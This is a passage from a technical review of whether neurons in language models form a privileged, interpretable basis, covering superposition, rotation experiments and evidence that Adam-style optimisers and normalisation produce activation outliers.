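Rotation can therefore change only how the total is distributed. If the neurons' scores were no more concentrated than the rotated ones, neurons would have no advantage for finding small circuits.

The neurons in a small circuit may also lack clear meanings. Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. This is good causal evidence about that group, but little evidence about a typical neuron in the circuit, because they chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions.

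### The recent case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that networks are much easier to read than most of the field believes. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He adds that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

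His summary gives no equivalent figure for random directions. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 90% comes from the neurons and how much from the way auditors group examples. Szegedy and colleagues' random directions also seemed to have one main function.

The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, does include random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute. The main results in its abstract, which concern the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are not stated relative to them:

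- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This applied to the model's experts, which are groups of neurons that the model switches on for some tokens and not others.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from descriptions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron, when the neuron was strongly active.

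Comparison with rotated axes would be too easy a test for the first result. After a random rotation, the largest 7.8% of coordinates hold about 38% of a vector's squared length. In the untrained ReLU layer described above, the largest 7.8% hold about 57%. Part of any advantage over rotated axes would therefore come from the nonlinearity rather than from training. The second result also needs a comparison with untrained networks, because descriptions of SAE latents from random transformers predicted the latents' activity too. The third result is harder to explain away, because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses.

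inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. This makes a complete account of any one prediction harder to read, though it doesn't show that the individual neurons are mixed.

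In the same study, neurons in experts looked unusually selective, but each expert processes only the tokens that the model's router sends to it. As a control in two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

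*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

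This is better evidence than a low rate of mixed activations would be. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active. However, their summary of the first part reports no comparison with random vectors, and the 1% figure needs one. A random vector might also rarely show two concepts, because it shows none. It would be more useful to compare how often neurons and random vectors each show exactly one clear concept.

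### What the superposition view predicts

The main rival account is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

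Defenders of superposition can accept nearly every result in this section, because their view doesn't imply that neurons are as mixed as random directions. A neuron that serves two unrelated features is far less mixed than a random combination of 4,096 neurons, and it would do better on Network Dissection's count, on sparse probes and probably on circuit size. Those tests refute the claim that the native axes are arbitrary, but they don't show that each neuron has only one meaning, which is what defenders of superposition deny.

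They can also question how auditors decide that two things are related. Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons as cases of "recursive generalization". One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself". He watched some neurons develop this way during training, which is evidence for those neurons. But after seeing a neuron's top examples, a person can find a link between almost any two topics. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes the response to cats and cars to a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

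Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from training versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated features, the small versions should have done so. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. He also reports that architectural changes made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret without making the model larger. A defender of superposition could reply that an image classifier with 1,000 classes needs far fewer features than a language model, so the result may not carry over.

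A fairer control for the 90% estimate would mix neurons in pairs. A researcher would take two unrelated neurons with activations $a$ and $b$, such as the ones for Donald Trump and the Titanic that Cammarata mentions, and show auditors the sum $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ alongside real neurons without saying which is which. Unlike a full rotation, this keeps the activations sparse, and the researcher knows the correct answer is two unrelated jobs. The difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, would be a bad choice because if both neurons were mainly active in the positive direction, each pole would have a single job and the mixture would pass. If auditors found one main job in most of the sums, the estimate would be weak evidence about neurons. If they recognised most of the sums as mixtures and still found one main job in 90% of real neuron poles, superposition would be much harder to defend.

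## Rotating or retraining the network itself

The rotated comparisons in the last two sections changed only the coordinates in which researchers measured activations. Researchers can also rotate the network itself, during or after training. This can show whether the axes matter to the computation and why training favours them, but one version cannot change the network's behaviour.

### Rotating a whole model without changing its function

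Suppose a layer reads the residual stream $x$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, computes $y$, and adds $yW_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. If we rotate the stream to $xR$ and replace the two matrices with $R^\top W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}R$, then

$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{in}})=xW_{\text{in}},\qquad xR+yW_{\text{out}}R=(x+yW_{\text{out}})R$$

The layer receives the same numbers as before, and the stream stays rotated by $R$ after the layer adds its output. If we make the same change to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the model makes identical predictions.

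Rotating the network preserves its function only if the normalisation step before each layer does not depend on the choice of axes. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. It turns (5, 0) into (1.41, 0) and the rotated vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), which is the same result, rotated. But many models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. With gains of 2 and 1, the two results have lengths of 2.83 and 2.04, so the rotation changes the function. Using a single gain for all coordinates avoids this, as does multiplying the gains into the next matrix before rotating.

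An unchanged loss is therefore no evidence about whether the coordinates have meanings, but engineers find the guarantee that rotation won't change the loss useful. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) describes QuaRot, a compression method that rotates a trained model to spread out its extreme activations so that low-precision numbers can represent them.

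The guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic, so Elhage and colleagues could use such a rotation to test whether a model relied on its native axes because of rounding. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that models keep large and small features in separate coordinates because adding floating-point numbers of very different sizes loses precision. The tested model, whose normalisation had a single gain, performed as well as one with ordinary normalisation and had activations at least as heavy-tailed. Rotation barely affected its loss, so the trained model didn't need its native axes for precision, although rounding could still have influenced which axes it learned to use.

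### Rotating without adjusting the weights

If a researcher rotates the residual stream at one layer without changing the weights, the next layer reads the wrong directions. A large random rotation will ruin almost any trained model, even one whose coordinates are arbitrary, because its weights fit the unrotated activations. Damage alone is therefore not evidence that the axes are special. A useful test compares rotations of the same size in different directions.

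Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, made such a comparison in 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. Attention moves information between tokens by averaging vectors called values. Oskin turned these vectors towards the directions that the model's final step uses to choose the next token, and compared the increase in loss with that from random rotations by the same angle:

| Angle | Distance moved, as a share of vector length | Damage relative to a random rotation |
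|---|---|---|
| 10° | 17% | 64 times |
| 20° | 35% | 84 times |
| 40° | 68% | 16 times |

The figures are averages over five models, with four random rotations for each. The ratio falls at 40° because a rotation that large does considerable damage in any direction. The ratios don't show how large the damage was, since 64 times a negligible loss can still be small.

Oskin's explanation is that averaging would blur the tokens' predictions if the values already pointed towards the output directions. To test this, he applied the same rotations but let each token keep its own value instead of averaging. The ratios fell to 1.05 at 10° and 1.14 at 20°. This supports his explanation if he measured the damage relative to a model with the averaging already removed. If he measured it relative to the intact model, the figures for both rotations would include the large damage from removing the averaging,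 which would push the ratio towards 1 whether or not his explanation is right.

Oskin also found that attention's contributions lie between 75° and 96° from the final prediction at every layer. Unrelated directions are usually close to 90° apart, so these angles are much weaker evidence than the rotation experiment. Feed-forward layers don't average over tokens, but their contributions lie at similar angles through most of the network. He suggests this is because they share a workspace with attention.

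The experiment is evidence that the output directions are special, but it provides no evidence about the native coordinates. If we rotated the entire model and adjusted its weights to compensate, the output directions would rotate too, and every ratio would stay the same.

### Rotating before a nonlinearity and retraining the rest

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* tested the axes of individual neurons. It started with a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy. It multiplied the first layer's outputs by a random rotation before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones. It then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

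Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the error grew as the procedure reached later layers. Giving the frozen layers random weights increased the error by a similar amount, so the rotated layers were about as unhelpful as untrained ones, even though they contained the same learned weights in mixed form. This comparison separates the effect of the rotation from the effect of having fewer layers left to train.

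The rotation has to come before the nonlinearity, because the next layer could exactly undo a rotation applied afterward. The experiment could have succeeded if most axes had worked equally well.

Its failure shows that the neurons' axes matter to the computation. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning or that only one set of axes would work. The same paper matched neurons between separately trained networks and found that the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed as the networks became 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

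### Building rotations into training

Elhage and colleagues also trained two transformers with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as an ordinary model.

Most of the shared-rotation result follows from algebra. Let $r$ be the stored residual stream and $S$ the shared rotation. Every layer reads $h=rS$ and writes its output back through $S^\top$, so $h$ changes exactly as the stream of an ordinary model would, with the same weights and gradients. Heavy tails should therefore appear in $h$, while the kurtosis of $r$ should be about 3. Only rounding could have changed this. The computer adds the layers' outputs together in $r$, so heavy tails caused by rounding in those additions should have appeared in $r$. They appeared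 in $h$ instead, which is good evidence against rounding as the cause but doesn't help distinguish between the other explanations.

The model with independent rotations was more informative. The kurtosis of its stream also had to be about 3, because training no longer treated the stored coordinates differently from any others, but each layer could still have produced heavy tails along the axes in which it read the stream. These tails were small and appeared mostly in early layers. A single layer therefore has little effect, and strong outliers seem to require many layers that use the same axes.

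This model is equivalent to an ordinary transformer whose optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) stores each matrix in its own rotated coordinates. An optimiser that ignored the axes would have trained it the same way as the ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, was the cause, but they did not claim to have proved it.

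### Why Adam can tell the axes apart

With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rotating the space of weights rotates every training step in the same way, as it did for probes trained by gradient descent, so training produces the same model in different coordinates. Adam treats each weight $w_i$ separately:

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, with the usual correction for the averages' starting values, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$. A gradient of (5, 0) moves one weight by about $\eta$. The rotated gradient (3, 4) moves both weights by about $\eta$, which makes the step longer, so it can't be a rotation of the step for (5, 0).

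The simplest test is to train the same model with each optimiser. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

The SGD result had to be near 0 unless something else favoured the native axes, because Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction and SGD cannot introduce one. The comparison mainly tests other causes, such as normalisation or rounding, and shows that they did not produce outliers without Adam in this model. However, the two optimisers also follow very different paths through training. He and colleagues partly address this with a small image classifier that SGD and Adam train at similar speeds, in which SGD still produced smaller outliers.

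### Keeping Adam but changing its axes

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a better control than SGD. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in those coordinates, and rotates the step back. It still adapts to gradients as Adam does, but not along the native axes.

The models were versions of GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters. Some used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing, whereas the ordinary softmax forces the head's weights to add up to 1. The table includes RMSProp, which keeps only Adam's running average of squared gradients. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

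| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One gain | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One gain | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | One gain | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | One gain | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
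| OrthoAdam | One gain per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

Changing Adam's axes lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3 with almost no effect on perplexity, which is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that design. But the last three rows show that rotating Adam isn't always enough to remove them. Per-coordinate gains, which LayerNorm also has, are another source of differences between the model's axes.

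The result with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, not on the coordinates of the residual stream, so it can't favour an axis by itself. If OrthoAdam had removed every preference for the native axes, the kurtosis should have been 3 with either softmax. Some other part of the training set-up probably still favoured them. In longer runs with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token, which attracts much of the attention in these models.

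### Larger models and other optimisers

Kaul and colleagues reduced the kurtosis on later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. They changed both the softmax and the optimiser at this size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Adam.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that scales the directions of a whole weight matrix rather than each weight separately. They also used a single normalisation gain and added a learned matrix to the word embeddings. The excess kurtosis of the model's activations, a measure of outliers, was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026),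 Muon alone did not reduce the outliers enough when Park, Lee and colleagues compared models of this size trained on 100 billion tokens.

He and colleagues separated the effects of the optimiser and the architecture more clearly in models with 125 million parameters. They compared Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam in rotated coordinates that it estimates during training. They also designed a transformer layer without standard normalisation. They calculated kurtosis from each unit's typical size over many inputs, so it equals 1, not 3, when all units have the same typical size.

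| Layer design | Adam | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without standard normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Each change greatly reduced the outliers, and the two together nearly eliminated them. They compared the two designs at 7 billion parameters using only Adam. Average kurtosis exceeded 600 with standard normalisation but peaked below 10 without it. Increasing Adam's $\epsilon$, which makes its steps adapt less to each weight, also kept the standard model's peak below 10, but it slowed training considerably. They conclude that the extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that treat each weight separately.

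Other training choices also affect activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), turning off weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, produced activations above 12,000 without improving predictions. Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning has much less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon on eight benchmarks and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four, slightly lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and practically no difference on the other two.

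Adam therefore matters, as the small-model experiments suggested, but the cause is more complicated than they implied. The best evidence that Adam's axes matter comes from models with about 130 million parameters, where researchers changed those axes and little else. Results from models with 1.4 billion parameters are consistent with this, but those experiments changed several things at once. The 7-billion-parameter experiments did not use a rotated optimiser.

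### Does Adam benefit from the native axes?

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues tested whether the weights' native axes help Adam learn in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024). Like OrthoAdam, they rotated gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated the resulting updates back, but they varied which weights the rotation mixed. This test would be uninformative with SGD because no rotation would change the loss curve.

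Mixing all the weights slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a transformer that classifies images. It had little effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. Mixing weights only within each layer did less harm than mixing across layers, and mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm.

These differences help explain why OrthoAdam and the independent rotations of Elhage and colleagues harm training so little. Both mix weights within a matrix but not between layers, so Adam can still take larger steps in one layer than in another, even though it no longer uses the native axes of the residual stream.

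Maes and colleagues also found that choosing the rotation from the main directions of each layer's gradient made GPT-2 learn faster than it did without rotation. So the native axes are better for Adam than randomly mixed ones, but not the best available. This result concerns learning speed, and the native axes of the weights could speed up training even if no single activation had a clear meaning.

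### Training a network to use chosen axes

Oskin tried to choose a network's axes in advance. For each run, he drew a random set of axes and penalized correlations between the activations along them in the first six of the twelve layers. He also kept those layers' outputs at right angles to the final prediction and inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network.

Seven of eight runs produced usable models. The sum of squared correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller along the chosen axes than along comparison axes, including others drawn in the same way. It was still four times smaller after the five directions with the most variation were removed, so a few dominant directions don't explain the result. Accuracy on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of ordinary models, while perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

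Oskin also identified a way this test could have been vacuous. One of his inserted rotations only reorders the coordinates and flips some signs. If he had chosen the native axes as the target, coordinates that were uncorrelated before this rotation would also have been uncorrelated after it. The comparison would then have given a ratio of exactly 1 whether or not the network had adopted the target axes. Drawing the target axes at random avoids this.

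The experiment shows that a network can adopt arbitrary axes with little loss of performance, but uncorrelated coordinates need not be meaningful. Any set of activations is uncorrelated along its principal components, so the penalty mainly pushes the network to align those components with the chosen axes. The evidence also comes from one small architecture, and only five of its nine ordinary training runs produced usable models.

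### Outliers and meaning

The optimiser experiments explain why some residual-stream coordinates become extreme, but they don't show whether the other coordinates have meanings. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found sparser activations in models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, than in models trained with Muon. This doesn't necessarily mean that Adam gives more coordinates specialised roles, because the paper's sparsity measure, $\|x\|_1/(\sqrt d\,\|x\|_2)$, also responds to outliers. It is about 0.80 for Gaussian activations, and a single value of 100 among 1,280 coordinates would lower it to about 0.3, even if the rest remained Gaussian.

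De Varda and colleagues compared separately trained models and standardised each unit, which makes their comparison less sensitive to outliers. They found that native axes matched slightly better than rotated ones, but they did not vary the optimiser. A useful next step would be to train pairs of models with Adam and a single normalisation gain. If native axes still matched better, the shared axes could not depend on per-coordinate gains, and Adam would be the most likely cause. If the advantage disappeared, the per-coordinate gains would probably be necessary for it.
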